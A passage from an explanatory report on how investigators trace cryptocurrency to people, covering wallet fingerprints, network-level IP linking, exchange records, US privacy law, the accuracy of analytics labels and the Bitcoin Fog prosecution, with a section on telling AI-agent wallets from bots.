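Habits alone were therefore far from enough to identify an owner, even though these people had advertised their names and presumably weren't hiding. Someone who keeps a separate address for illegal business may use it at different hours and with different services, which would make it harder to match. The results are more useful to an investigator who has already narrowed the search to a few addresses.

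A rare habit can reveal far more than an average one. Béres and colleagues also studied Tornado Cash, an Ethereum mixer that accepts only fixed amounts so that nobody can match a withdrawal to a deposit by its size. Most wallets set the fee rate as a whole number of gwei, a small unit of ether. One depositor had chosen 5.130909091 gwei, and 140 blocks later a withdrawal to a different address had the same rate. Such matches linked 80 of the 1,272 withdrawals from the 0.1-ether pool to deposits. The total rose to 218, or 17.1 percent, when the study included withdrawals by people who had used the same address to deposit and withdraw, or had sent money directly between the two addresses.

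Timing also exposed users, because most of the linked users had withdrawn within a day of depositing. If an analyst assumes that everyone does this, the average number of possible deposits behind a 0.1-ether withdrawal falls from about 400 to 12. But the assumption is wrong for users who wait longer, and the researchers had no independent record of who owned the linked addresses. Ethereum also changed its fee system in 2021, so the fee results may not hold for newer transactions.

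### Where a transaction entered the network

Other evidence comes from network traffic rather than the ledger. Someone who runs many of the network's computers, called nodes, can record which internet (IP) address sent each transaction first. An internet provider may be able to tell the police which customer was using that address at the time.

The first node that a listener sees sending a transaction may only have forwarded it. A listener can guess the source more accurately by filling most of a node's incoming connections, because Bitcoin nodes tend to send their owners' transactions to more neighbours than they send other people's. This method works better against one known target than against the whole network.

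Timing can also link payments from the same phone. Biryukov and Tikhomirov, of the University of Luxembourg, tested this on several Android wallets and reported that a moderately resourceful attacker could link one device's transactions with "relatively high accuracy". Older versions of Bitcoin Core rebroadcast payments they had received, so an attacker could send a tiny sum to a known address and watch for the node that repeated it, according to Bitcoin Magazine.

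An entity nicknamed LinkingLion appears to be collecting this kind of data, and presumably links transactions to IP addresses. The Bitcoin developer blog b10c.me, which has followed it, reported in March 2024 that its activity had fallen. There is little public evidence on how often such collectors identify the right person today. Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses, defeats the simple version of the method, and a virtual private network replaces the user's address with its operator's. Many phone wallets send transactions through their maker's server, so only the company's address is visible to other nodes. Béres and colleagues add that methods designed for Bitcoin's network don't transfer directly to Ethereum's. As with discarded transactions, nobody can collect the network data afterwards.

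A wallet company's server may be a better source than the network, since it receives the user's IP address along with every address the wallet looks up. Users also give their addresses away. *Privately running wallet privacy heuristics on your own UTXOs*, a developer's post from June 2026, describes websites that estimate how much a wallet's history reveals. Many visitors had pasted in their extended public key, from which anyone can calculate a series of the wallet's addresses. A site that kept these keys could have linked each visitor's addresses without heuristics.

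### People, bots and AI agents

Automated wallets have traded on blockchains for years, and most follow fixed rules. An AI agent here means an AI system that carries out tasks by itself and can sign transactions. If investigators could tell the two apart by their behaviour, they might learn early on whether to expect a person behind a wallet. The best evidence so far comes from a payment protocol designed for AI agents.

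The x402 protocol lets a program pay for data or computing as it uses them. The program requests something from a website, receives a price, and signs an authorisation to pay in a stablecoin, usually USDC. A company called a facilitator then puts the payment on the blockchain and covers the fee. Since the facilitator submits the transaction, the payer's fee habits don't appear in the record.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined x402 payments on Base, a blockchain related to Ethereum, from September 2025 to June 2026. They counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents each. Supporters had cited such totals as proof that AI agents were already buying services on a large scale. Ling and colleagues wanted to know how many of the payments had gone from one party to another.

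They first grouped wallets by operator. Two wallets went into the same group if the same address had funded them, often with identical sums, or if their addresses had an ending too unusual to be shared by coincidence. Because exchanges fund many unrelated wallets, a funder counted only if nearly all its payments went to one fleet of wallets and the address those wallets paid. It took the 112 busiest wallets to account for just over half of the payments before this grouping, but only three operators after it.

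A shared funder doesn't prove shared control. A company that manages wallets for its customers' AI agents may fund them all from one treasury, which looks the same on the ledger as somebody funding many wallets to fake activity. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money ever left the group, since a real seller has no reason to return its income to whoever funded its customers.

In one group, linked to an operator called lnpay, a funder gave 337 wallets either 40 or 50 USDC each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98.34 percent of its income to the funder. Because a little money left the group, the researchers classified these payments as internal rather than fictitious.

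| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or no money ever left the group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal: payer and payee belonged to the same group, but some money left it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed: the payment went outside any known group | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Only the payments in the first row are proven to be manufactured. Three wallets made nearly all of the self-payments, about 27 million, and stopped within two seconds of one another. Internal payments may reflect real work that a company records on the blockchain for its customers. If we give the benefit of the doubt to every group with no evidence beyond a shared funder, the combined share of payments in the first two rows falls from 85 to 72 percent. Of the unattributed money, only $187,861 went to services listed in the protocol's main catalogue.

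These results concern whether payments were real, but the methods can't show what kind of mind or program made them. Many of the usual signs of a bot don't help, because a genuine AI agent and a script that fakes sales may both pay the same tenth of a cent thousands of times a day.

The times of day when payers were active were more promising. For every payer with at least 50 payments, Ling and colleagues calculated how strongly the payment rate varied over 24 hours, with zero meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for customers of advertised services, 0.12 for wallets in the operators' groups and 0.08 for payers in the fictitious category. A randomly chosen customer would score higher than a randomly chosen fictitious payer about 85 percent of the time.

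A daily rhythm doesn't prove that a person made the payments, because an AI agent that works only when its user gives it tasks will also follow the user's day. A simple script and an AI agent left to run on its own may both work around the clock. Perfectly regular intervals suggest a timer, which either a script or an AI agent can use.

Names and registrations don't reliably show that an AI controls a wallet either. Anyone can register, so even a complete entry isn't proof. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 entries in a public registry for AI agents, all created within eight hours in January 2026. The entries belonged to 394 wallets, ten of which held more than half of them. Only 72 entries led to a readable description of the agent.

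Many products sold as AI traders may not trade on their own. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects with an AI label, then studied ten investment projects, two popular software frameworks and 11 agent treasuries more closely. It found that most agents did not execute trades autonomously, which developers confirmed in interviews. Even on platforms that had launched more than 17,000 agents, most had only "basic API integrations", meaning simple connections to other software. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* attributes the paper to IC3, a research group that studies cryptocurrencies.

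The trading data end in November 2025, so newer agents may well be more independent. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* also acknowledges that it is hard to tell from public blockchain data alone whether an agent trades by itself or a person approves its trades. If an AI proposes a trade and its owner approves it, the ledger records the same signature and transfer as if the AI had acted alone.

No published study appears to have tested these traits on wallets known to be controlled by an AI. Ling and colleagues came closest, with a model that flagged 87.8 percent of the 457,400 payers in the unattributed category as behaving like manufactured ones. But the model was trained on the opinions of seven people who judged from summaries of 500 payers whether demand was real, with no record of who or what held the keys.

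A proper test would give similar tasks and similar sums to people, ordinary scripts and several AI models, record who controlled each wallet, and ask analysts to sort the wallets by type of controller without seeing that record. Some of the AI agents would need instructions to imitate a person's hours and spending. Investigators can often show that a wallet is automated, but until someone runs such a test, they have no tested way to tell from the ledger whether an AI is running it.

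## How do exchange records turn an address into a name?

Clustering and wallet fingerprints can link addresses but can't identify their owner. Investigators usually go to an exchange for the name, because people who want to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money often need an account at one.

### From a deposit to a person

Suppose the thief who copied Ana's keys moves the stolen 0.8 bitcoin through several new addresses and then to a deposit address at an exchange. An investigator follows the transfers, and the analytics software labels the last address with the exchange's name but can't identify the customer.

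The investigator then sends the exchange a subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over records, or asks the police in the exchange's country for help. The exchange looks up the account and returns the customer's identity documents and bank details, typically along with a history of deposits and withdrawals and a log of the IP addresses and devices used to sign in. The bank can confirm who received the money, the IP addresses may lead to a household, and the withdrawals may reveal addresses that clustering rules had not connected to the thief.

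Investigators use the ledger to find the exchange that holds the customer's record, then ask the exchange for that record, which contains the customer's name. If they have linked an address to the wrong exchange, the exchange will normally reply that the address isn't one of its own, so this kind of mistake tends to come to light early.

Investigators can also work backwards from a criminal service to the people who paid it, as they did with users of the child abuse site Welcome to Video. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described one such investigation in *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020). Federal agents were investigating a website that accepted bitcoin for child abuse material. An outside company analysed the blockchain for them and identified a cluster of addresses that the site controlled. The agents then served a grand jury subpoena on the exchange Coinbase, asking for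 all information on every customer whose account had sent bitcoin to the cluster. Richard Gratkowski was one of those customers. The agents used Coinbase's records to obtain a warrant to search his house, where they found a hard drive containing illegal material, and Gratkowski admitted using the site.

A labelling error would have been harder to spot in this case, because Coinbase could confirm that Gratkowski had paid a certain address but could not know whether the address belonged to the website. The independent evidence came from the hard drive and the admission.

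### Where the labels come from

The simplest way to label a service is to use it. An analyst opens an account at an exchange, deposits a small sum and watches which main wallet collects it. A test purchase identifies a darknet market's addresses in the same way. The analyst can then extend the label from one confirmed address to its whole cluster, so a few small payments may be enough to name thousands of addresses.

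Police sometimes seize a service's servers, and its database may list the addresses it gave to each customer. Exchanges, many of them clients of the analytics firms, can also confirm which addresses are theirs, as services did for the clusters in Kappos and colleagues' test. Other addresses are already public. Victims post the ones extortionists gave them, the US Treasury publishes those of sanctioned people, and some exchanges list their main wallets to prove they still hold their customers' money.

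Outsiders can trace money to an exchange using public sources alone. In 2025, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 37 media partners published *The Coin Laundry*, an investigation that examined money leaving Huione Group, a Cambodian financial firm that Chinese crime gangs used for laundering. Huione had printed some of its addresses in a Chinese-language quarterly report. Reporters followed the stablecoin USDT from three of them to more than 35,000 deposit addresses, then checked that these forwarded their funds to the main wallets of Binance or OKX, two of the largest exchanges. To confirm who owned the main wallets, they used several sources, including the exchanges' published reserves.

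The commercial firms have far larger collections, but their best sources of data are also their customers. ICIJ found that some of the biggest firms hesitate to publicly link mainstream exchanges to dirty money. This is a reason for caution about the statistics they choose to publish, but it isn't evidence that their labels are wrong.

### Why American agents don't need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police need a warrant from a judge for most searches. Gratkowski argued that the agents had violated the amendment by analysing the blockchain and by obtaining Coinbase's records with only a subpoena.

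The Fifth Circuit rejected both arguments under the third-party doctrine, which holds that people generally have no constitutional right to privacy in information they voluntarily give to others. The Supreme Court had applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. In 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, it made an exception for mobile phone location records, which phones create automatically and which reveal where a person goes all day. The Fifth Circuit thought Coinbase was more like a bank, because its records cover only currency transactions and customers must act to make each one. The claim to privacy on the blockchain was weaker still, because every Bitcoin user can read the blockchain.

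The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, disagreed, arguing that courts had already got the rule wrong for banks and that one of cryptocurrency's great merits is bringing the privacy of cash to digital payments.

A tax investigation tested the rule on a much larger scale. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2025), Coinbase reported 5.9 million customers by 2017, yet only 800 to 900 Americans had declared bitcoin sales on electronic tax forms for 2013 to 2015. The comparison is rough, since the two figures cover different years and people who only bought bitcoin had no gain to declare. But the gap was still large, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted to identify the people who accounted for it.

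In 2016 the IRS served Coinbase with a "John Doe" summons, which a court can authorise when the agency is investigating a group of taxpayers whose names it doesn't know. It asked for records on every US customer who had made a transaction from 2013 to 2015. Coinbase refused, and the IRS narrowed its demand to the 14,355 accounts with at least $20,000 of one type of transaction in a single year. In November 2017 a federal court in California ordered Coinbase to hand over some of the records the IRS still wanted.

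| Records the IRS still wanted | Did the court order them? |
|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, address and taxpayer number | Yes |
| Transaction logs, with the names of counterparties | Yes |
| Account statements | Yes |
| Copies of passports or driving licences | No |
| Wallet addresses and public keys | No |
| Coinbase's background checks on the customer | No |
| Agreements giving other people access to the account | No |
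| Correspondence with the customer | No |

James Harper, a Coinbase customer, learned in 2019 that the IRS had information on his account. He maintained that he had declared everything, and sued to make the agency return or destroy the records. The First Circuit's *Harper v. Werfel* (2024) sets out the privacy objection, which several outside groups developed in support of him. Unlike a bank statement, which reveals the payments printed on it, an exchange record may reveal a customer's address on the blockchain, and with it every other payment from that address, past or future. A summons for three years of records could therefore expose payments from a much longer period, including some that never involved Coinbase.

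The IRS denied having received any addresses, but the judges agreed with Harper that exposure was likely, either directly or through analysis of the transaction data. An amount and a date are often enough to find a payment on the ledger. The First Circuit held that this did not change the outcome, because the information was still financial, like a bank's, and Coinbase's terms had warned customers that it might disclose their data to law enforcement. The judges also saw no reason why publishing payments under a pseudonym should create a stronger expectation of privacy than making them privately through a bank. Harper could have avoided exchanges with some technical effort.

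Shaw reported for Thomson Reuters that several states and policy groups urged the Supreme Court to take the case. The Court refused on June 30, 2025, and InvestmentNews' *Supreme Court slaps down challenge to IRS summons for Coinbase user data* (2025) notes that the Court gave no reason. A refusal leaves the lower court's decision standing but doesn't endorse its reasoning.

The rule may be less secure than it once looked. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained about two hours of a suspect's phone location data from Google. The government pointed out that users had switched the feature on themselves, which is similar to a point the Fifth Circuit had relied on about Coinbase's customers, but the majority was not persuaded. But the Court also repeated that location data differ in kind from bank records, so exchange records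 probably remain unprotected for now.

Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision "casts serious doubt" on the third-party doctrine for digital information. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects disputes over "reverse" requests, in which the authorities ask a company to search its records for unknown users who match a description. The subpoena used to find Gratkowski and the Coinbase summons were both requests of this kind.

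### How much criminal money reaches exchanges

Customer records help only if the money passes through a company that keeps them. It can avoid such companies if, for example, an AI holds the keys and never opens an account. Nobody can measure the exact share of criminal funds that goes through exchanges, because analytics firms can count only the addresses they have identified as criminal.

Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. About a fifth of this, $16.1 billion, went through Chinese-language laundering networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). In a passage of its report carried by Asia Times, Chainalysis links these networks' growing share of scam proceeds to a steady decline in the use of centralised exchanges, possibly because exchanges can freeze funds.

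The *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) found that the proceeds of scams, hacks, drug sales and other crimes on Ethereum and Tron (a blockchain popular for USDT transfers) converged on a small number of centralised services where the holders could cash out.

Both findings could be right if criminals now pay a laundering network and the network later cashes out at an exchange. ICIJ's evidence fits this. Its reporters and their partners interviewed 45 victims of cryptocurrency scams, and in most cases the money had moved on to accounts at major exchanges. Binance accounts received at least $408 million from Huione between July 2024 and July 2025. OKX accounts received at least $226 million in about five months, including more than $161 million after the US Treasury had named Huione a primary money laundering concern. These sums may include some legitimate transfers.

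Exchanges prefer a narrower measure, "direct exposure", which usually means money that arrives straight from an address labelled as criminal. A launderer can keep money out of this figure by first sending it through one unlabelled address. ICIJ reported in a later article that Binance cited Chainalysis data to claim that its direct exposure to illicit funds had fallen by at least 96 percent since early 2023.

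### When the record names the wrong person

A father in Minnesota lost more than $1 million to a fake investment platform. A private investigator traced over $500,000 of it to customer accounts at Binance and other exchanges, and ICIJ confirmed the trace with outside experts. Binance answered a subpoena in the case, so every step of the usual method worked.

One customer file from an exchange contains a photograph of a woman in front of a corrugated metal wall and a home address in a rural Chinese village. More than $7 million in USDT had passed through the account within months. Another account belonged, on paper, to a 24-year-old woman in a village in Myanmar where most people cook over firewood. It had moved $2 million in nine months, more than a thousand times the country's average annual salary. Neither file recorded where the money came from or what business the customer was in.

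Erin West, a former prosecutor who reviewed the files, thought they looked like records of money mule accounts, which criminals open in the names of people unconnected with the transactions. Alternatively, trafficking victims held in scam compounds may have opened them. An exchange's checks may catch a forged passport, but a real person who sells or lends an identity can pass them. The name on such an account may be another victim's, though the login data and later withdrawals may still point to whoever ran it.

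The trail can also end with a broker. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* (2026) describes laundering groups that advertise on Telegram and rely on "guarantee" platforms, which hold the payment in escrow until both sides deliver. Cash desks and couriers exchange cryptocurrency for banknotes. These businesses have little reason to keep honest customer records.

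Some brokers use regulated exchanges themselves. Elena Chirkinyan, a leading figure in a Russian-speaking laundering network that British police broke up in 2024, arranged bulk trades between cryptocurrency and ordinary money through an account at the American exchange Kraken. An exchange's records of such an account can identify a launderer, but they won't show whose money was laundered.

Swap services cause a similar problem. After North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, they converted much of the ether to bitcoin through a service called THORChain. Five Binance deposit addresses received more than $900 million in ether from THORChain in ten days. ICIJ found no evidence that the hackers controlled those accounts. The ether had probably changed owners during the swaps, so Binance's files would have contained the names of the traders who bought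 it.

### Exchanges that don't answer, and police who don't ask

US agents can compel Coinbase to answer a subpoena, but they depend on foreign authorities to get records from an exchange with no American presence, and those authorities may take months or do nothing. If an exchange never checked its customers' identities, it has no name to provide.

Even large exchanges may know less about their customers than their rules suggest. More than a dozen former compliance workers told ICIJ and the Toronto Star that they could hardly keep pace with criminals. A former OKX analyst reported being expected to clear each alert within a few minutes. Alessio Della Santa, who worked in compliance at Binance until September 2024, said staff could not see important customer details such as home addresses, and that accounts with apparent links to crime stayed open as a result. OKX replied that experienced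 staff and AI monitoring ensure a thorough review of every alert. Binance said it cannot block incoming deposits, which is true of any address, but an exchange can freeze the account that receives them.

Often the police never send a request. Most of the victims ICIJ interviewed who had gone to the police saw no progress in their cases. Carrissa Weber, who lives near Calgary, lost more than $25,000 to a fake recruiter who first contacted her in March 2025, and the authorities told her not to expect the money back. ICIJ easily traced most of the money to two deposit accounts at OKX and sent the exchange the details in August. In late October, OKX replied that it had frozen the accounts earlier that month. It had kept them under enhanced monitoring since November 2024, four months before the recruiter contacted Weber.

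## How accurate are the attributions, and have courts accepted them?

An exchange can correct investigators who wrongly attribute an address to it, but a mixer or darknet market won't, so a wrong label on a criminal service can go unnoticed for years unless police seize the service's records. Researchers at Delft University of Technology published a comparison of attributions with such records in August 2025. Eighteen months earlier, a US judge had to decide whether a jury could hear tracing evidence whose error rate nobody had established.

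### False positives, precision and coverage

Suppose a darknet market has used 10,000 addresses. An analytics firm has labelled 3,010 addresses as the market's, and 3,000 of those labels are correct. The other ten are false positives, addresses the firm wrongly assigned to the market.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | Labelled addresses that belong to somebody else | 10 ÷ 3,010 | 0.3% of labels |
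| Precision | Share of the labelled addresses that are correct | 3,000 ÷ 3,010 | 99.7% |
| Recall | Share of the market's true addresses that the firm found | 3,000 ÷ 10,000 | 30% |

For a single service, recall is the same as coverage, the share of the service's true addresses that a firm has labelled correctly. The firm in the example hardly ever names the wrong owner, but it has missed 7,000 addresses. A cautious firm can easily get these figures because it labels an address only when the evidence is strong. If it accepted weaker evidence, it would find more of the market's addresses but also mislabel more addresses that belong to other people.

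A false positive can make a suspect of someone unconnected to the crime. The agents who found Richard Gratkowski asked Coinbase for every customer who had paid the cluster of addresses attributed to the website, so a wrong address in that cluster would have put every customer who had paid that address on the list. The number of people affected depends on how many paid the address, so one wrong address could affect more people than a hundred others.

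Missed addresses can also lead to the wrong person, even if every label in the software is right. An analyst who doesn't recognise a mixer's address may take it for a private wallet, keep following the coins and arrive at another of the mixer's customers.

### Chainalysis's labels and three seized services

Lubbertsen and colleagues at Delft compared Chainalysis's attributions with data from three criminal services that police had seized: the mixer BestMixer and the darknet markets Hansa and Wall Street Market. The data served as ground truth, a reliable record of which addresses each service had used.

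The researchers first interviewed front-line investigators about how they trace cryptocurrency, then chose three comparisons that reflect this work. The first measures how far the two lists of addresses overlap. The second compares money flows, because a firm could miss thousands of nearly empty addresses and still account for most of a market's income, or find most of the addresses but miss the one with the money. The third takes account of the roles that addresses play within a service.

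Chainalysis's attributions were between 24.54 and 94.85 percent accurate, and fewer than 0.5 percent were false positives, meaning that when Chainalysis named an owner, it was almost always right. Lubbertsen and colleagues call this a "reliable lower bound", so the accuracy figures are best understood as coverage. At the low end, Chainalysis missed about three quarters of what belonged to the service.

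Coverage depended heavily on certain key addresses. If a market gathers its customers' deposits at one address, a firm that identifies that address can use it to find many of the others, while a firm that overlooks it may miss most of the market. Coverage also changed over time, so an investigator who repeats a search a year later may get a different total. When the researchers added a second provider's data, they found that such results are hard to generalise, so a police force that uses another company's software can't assume that Chainalysis's error rate applies to that software.

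An error rate below 0.5 percent is very good, but it could still mean nearly 500 wrong addresses in a list of 100,000. The study covers only three services, all of which closed long before it was published. The police forces that seize such services' records are among the analytics firms' customers, so the firms may know more about a closed market than about one still operating.

Chainalysis has used the study to support its claims of accuracy. A critical article on those claims, carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, points out that the study was narrow. It measured which addresses lay inside or outside three illicit services. It didn't test whether analysts can identify exchange deposit addresses or follow funds through a chain of owners, the tasks that usually lead to a person. The range of results is just as important, because a buyer who hears only the 94.85 percent figure would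 expect nearly four times the coverage that the study found at the low end.

### The bare rule and the exchanges' own lists

Chainalysis combines several rules with labels that its staff have gathered and checked. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tested the multi-input heuristic by itself, using as ground truth the addresses that European cryptocurrency companies were legally required to report as their own.

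When the researchers looked only at the reported addresses, the rule never merged two of the reporting companies. It joined 71 percent of the pairs of addresses that belonged to the same company (a recall of 0.71).

However, one large company accounted for much of this success. Counting pairs gives large companies far more weight than small ones. Suppose one exchange reports 1,000 addresses and ten small firms report ten each. The exchange's addresses form 499,500 pairs, and the small firms' addresses form 450 in total. If the rule groups 850 of the exchange's addresses and none of the small firms', it recovers 72 percent of all pairs despite failing completely for ten of the eleven companies. Müller and colleagues did find near-complete failures for some companies.

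The results were much worse for full clusters, which include every address the rule drew in, whether or not a company had reported it. Precision was 0.36 and recall was 0.44. Precision can fall this far even if no cluster merges two reporting companies. Suppose a cluster has 36 addresses from one company's list and 64 that are on nobody's list. The narrower test ignores the 64, so the cluster has perfect precision, while the wider test counts them as errors. Some of the 64 may belong to the company if its report was incomplete, in which case the true precision would be higher. But an investigator who has only the cluster cannot tell which ones.

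| | Lubbertsen and colleagues | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they tested | Chainalysis's finished attributions | The multi-input heuristic alone |
| Whose addresses | Three seized criminal services | European companies with a duty to report |
| Wrong addresses | Fewer than 0.5% | None merged between reporting companies; precision of 0.36 on full clusters |
| Addresses found | 24.54% to 94.85% | Recall of 0.71 on reported addresses and 0.44 on full clusters |

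These results seem to conflict because the studies tested different things. A commercial firm can remove CoinJoins, split a suspicious cluster and leave doubtful addresses unlabelled. The bare rule includes none of these steps, so every address it matches goes into the cluster. The studies together suggest that much of a commercial label's reliability comes from the work done after the basic clustering. In all of them, results vary greatly from one service to another, so an average error rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of the particular cluster in a criminal case.

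Police forces sometimes use free software that relies mainly on the multi-input heuristic. The low false positive rate that Lubbertsen and colleagues measured does not apply to this software.

### The case against Roman Sterlingov

The most thorough legal test of tracing so far concerned Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that operated from 2011 to 2021. It paid its customers back at random times and in random amounts, for a fee of 2 to 2.5 percent. L33tz and Baydakova put the total it processed at close to $336 million. The government linked $78 million of that, just under a quarter, to darknet markets. The true share was probably higher, by an unknown amount, because labels cover only part of any market.

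Federal agents arrested Roman Sterlingov, a citizen of Russia and Sweden, at Los Angeles airport in April 2021. The case began with payments made in 2011. According to the government's affidavit, the buyer of the domain name bitcoinfog.com had paid with Liberty Reserve, a now-defunct digital currency. Investigators traced the money back through an exchange and several bitcoin transfers to a Mt. Gox account in Sterlingov's name.

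This trail consisted of payments between accounts, some of which had customer records, and it did not need a cluster of thousands of addresses. Its weakness was that every step had to be right, and the path that Kappos and colleagues found in this case had seven steps. If an analyst has a 95 percent chance of being right at each step, and the errors are independent, the whole path has about a 70 percent chance of being right. Account records can raise that figure considerably by confirming individual steps.

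The trail was also consistent with an innocent explanation. Sterlingov said he was only a customer of the mixer, and payments from a mixer look the same on the ledger whether the recipient owns it or just uses it. He could have bought a domain name for someone else.

The government seized two accounts at the exchange Kraken that it tied to Sterlingov, containing about $350,000 in cash and some cryptocurrency. Its analysts concluded that the money came from the mixer Bitcoin Fog. When Sterlingov asked for the money back to pay for lawyers and experts, he confirmed under oath that most, if not all, of it had passed through Bitcoin Fog. He called this "a common security practice", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 2023 ruling in *United States of America v. Roman Sterlingov*. His lawyers were arguing at the same time that blockchain analysis was unscientific.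 The admission is useful evidence about accuracy because defendants rarely confirm what an analyst has inferred about their money, though it doesn't bear on whether he ran the service.

### The dispute over Reactor

Prosecutors wanted Luke Scholl of the FBI and Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis to give expert testimony that drew on Reactor, the Chainalysis program that groups and labels addresses. The defence asked Judge Randolph Moss to exclude everything that relied on the program's clustering.

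A federal judge decides whether to admit expert testimony with the Daubert test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. The judge considers whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it, and whether it has a known error rate. A method can pass without meeting all of these conditions.

Sterlingov's lawyers, led by Tor Ekeland, called Reactor "junk science". They argued that Chainalysis could not state an error rate or cite peer-reviewed research supporting the program's accuracy. In court filings and hearings, the company and the prosecutors defended the program as reliable. The defence also wanted the source code. Chainalysis resisted, and Accounting Today's *Wall Street-backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial* reports that the company accused the defence of harassment and asked Moss to hold Sterlingov's team in contempt. Moss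 refused to give the defence the code, a decision that TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows* criticises.

In September 2023, the government's expert gave the defence extra material explaining the rules behind the Bitcoin Fog cluster, so that it could see which rule had added an address and repeat the step. Moss later ruled that Sterlingov's lawyers could study this material but Sterlingov himself could not, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions*. The material is probably more useful than the source code for checking a particular address, but the ruling kept it from the person who knew best which of the disputed payments were his own.

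Jonelle Still, who worked for CipherTrace, a Chainalysis competitor owned by Mastercard, wrote a 41-page expert report for the defence. According to Fortune (2024), Still called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and the government's investigation "massively incomplete", and objected that no standards body oversees the analytics industry. Mastercard withdrew the testimony in February 2024, telling the court that the data Still had relied on was also "unverifiable and unauditable".

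The withdrawal badly damaged the defence, which lost an expert with access to a rival set of labels, but it didn't answer the criticisms. If the owner of a large analytics firm couldn't vouch for the firm's data, that gave no reason to trust the industry's data in general. Still's point about the lack of a standards body remained true regardless of the quality of CipherTrace's records.

The Rage's *US Recommends 30-Year Prison Sentence For Alleged Bitcoin Fog Operator* includes two other critics of the tracing. Laurent Salat, who developed an open-source analysis tool, found "odd" results in the Bitcoin Fog cluster and suggested that the government's experts might have misdescribed the secret rules behind it. J.W. Verret, a forensic accountant, asked where the operator's profits had gone and counted 19,939 bitcoin in proceeds that nobody could account for.

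The government put total deposits at about 1.28 million bitcoin, and fees of 2 to 2.5 percent would come to between 26,000 and 32,000 bitcoin. The two Kraken accounts held about a tenth of one bitcoin, along with cash and other currencies. Someone who ran a mixer for ten years would be well placed to hide the profits, so their absence doesn't clear Sterlingov, but the ledger never showed the operator's income reaching him.

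### The ruling, the verdict and the appeal

Moss had heard the proposed experts over the summer of 2023 and explained the decision on Reactor in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), issued on February 29. He admitted the evidence, though he agreed with two of the defence's main points, that not every rule used in the case had been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis did not keep a central record of its errors. He still found substantial evidence that the program was "highly reliable—and, if anything, conservative".

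One reason was that others could check the results. Anyone can find addresses that spent together on the public ledger, and Moss wrote that a sceptic could confirm or challenge a particular cluster with "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work". This is a good argument for the multi-input heuristic, but a weaker one for rules based on patterns Chainalysis has associated with a particular service, because a critic can apply such a rule without learning how often it is wrong.

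Conventus Law's *The Bitcoin Fog Case* reports that Moss was also impressed that nobody had identified a false positive in extensive real-world use. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an innocent owner of a mislabelled address may never find out, and a company that doesn't collect its errors in one place will struggle to notice them. The Delft study later provided better evidence. It found a false positive rate of less than 0.5 percent, which fits Moss's description of the program as conservative, although it did not test Bitcoin Fog.

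After the ruling, the jury could still disbelieve the clusters, and the defence could still attack them at trial. The prosecution also had evidence besides Reactor. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) lists material found in Sterlingov's possession, online forum posts, IP address analysis, and ordinary tracing of the payments.

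In March 2024, after a month-long trial, the jury convicted Sterlingov on all four counts: money laundering, conspiracy to launder money, and two counts of running an unlicensed money transmitting business. Prosecutors recommended 30 years in prison. On November 8, Moss sentenced him to 12 years and six months, and the IRS announced the sentence the same day in *Bitcoin Fog operator sentenced for money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

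Moss also ordered Sterlingov to forfeit $395,563,025.39, the value of all deposits in Bitcoin Fog when they were made. A 2024 forfeiture opinion, also titled *United States of America v. Roman Sterlingov*, explains why this included honest customers' money. The law covers all property "involved in" the laundering, and the mixer had used legitimate deposits to disguise criminal ones. The court therefore needed to know only how much had entered the cluster, not which coins were criminal. A cluster that was too large would have increased the penalty.

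The jury separately approved the forfeiture of six specific holdings, including 1,354 bitcoin at an address the government attributed to Bitcoin Fog. Sterlingov objected that the address was now empty. Moss replied that if the coins were gone, the government could take other property instead.

Sterlingov appealed, arguing mainly that prosecutors had not tied him to a crime in Washington, where they had brought the case, and that the forensic evidence linking him to the laundering was circumstantial (Keely 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case in May 2026 and upheld the conviction on September 25. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the judges found the forensic evidence reliable enough to link Sterlingov to the mixer. He could still ask the Supreme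 Court to review the case.

The appeal decision makes it much harder to keep clustering evidence out of court in Washington, and judges elsewhere will probably take note. Appeals courts generally ask whether the trial judge made a reasonable decision about an expert and don't test the expert's software themselves, so the ruling isn't a scientific finding about Reactor.

### Leads, seizures and convictions

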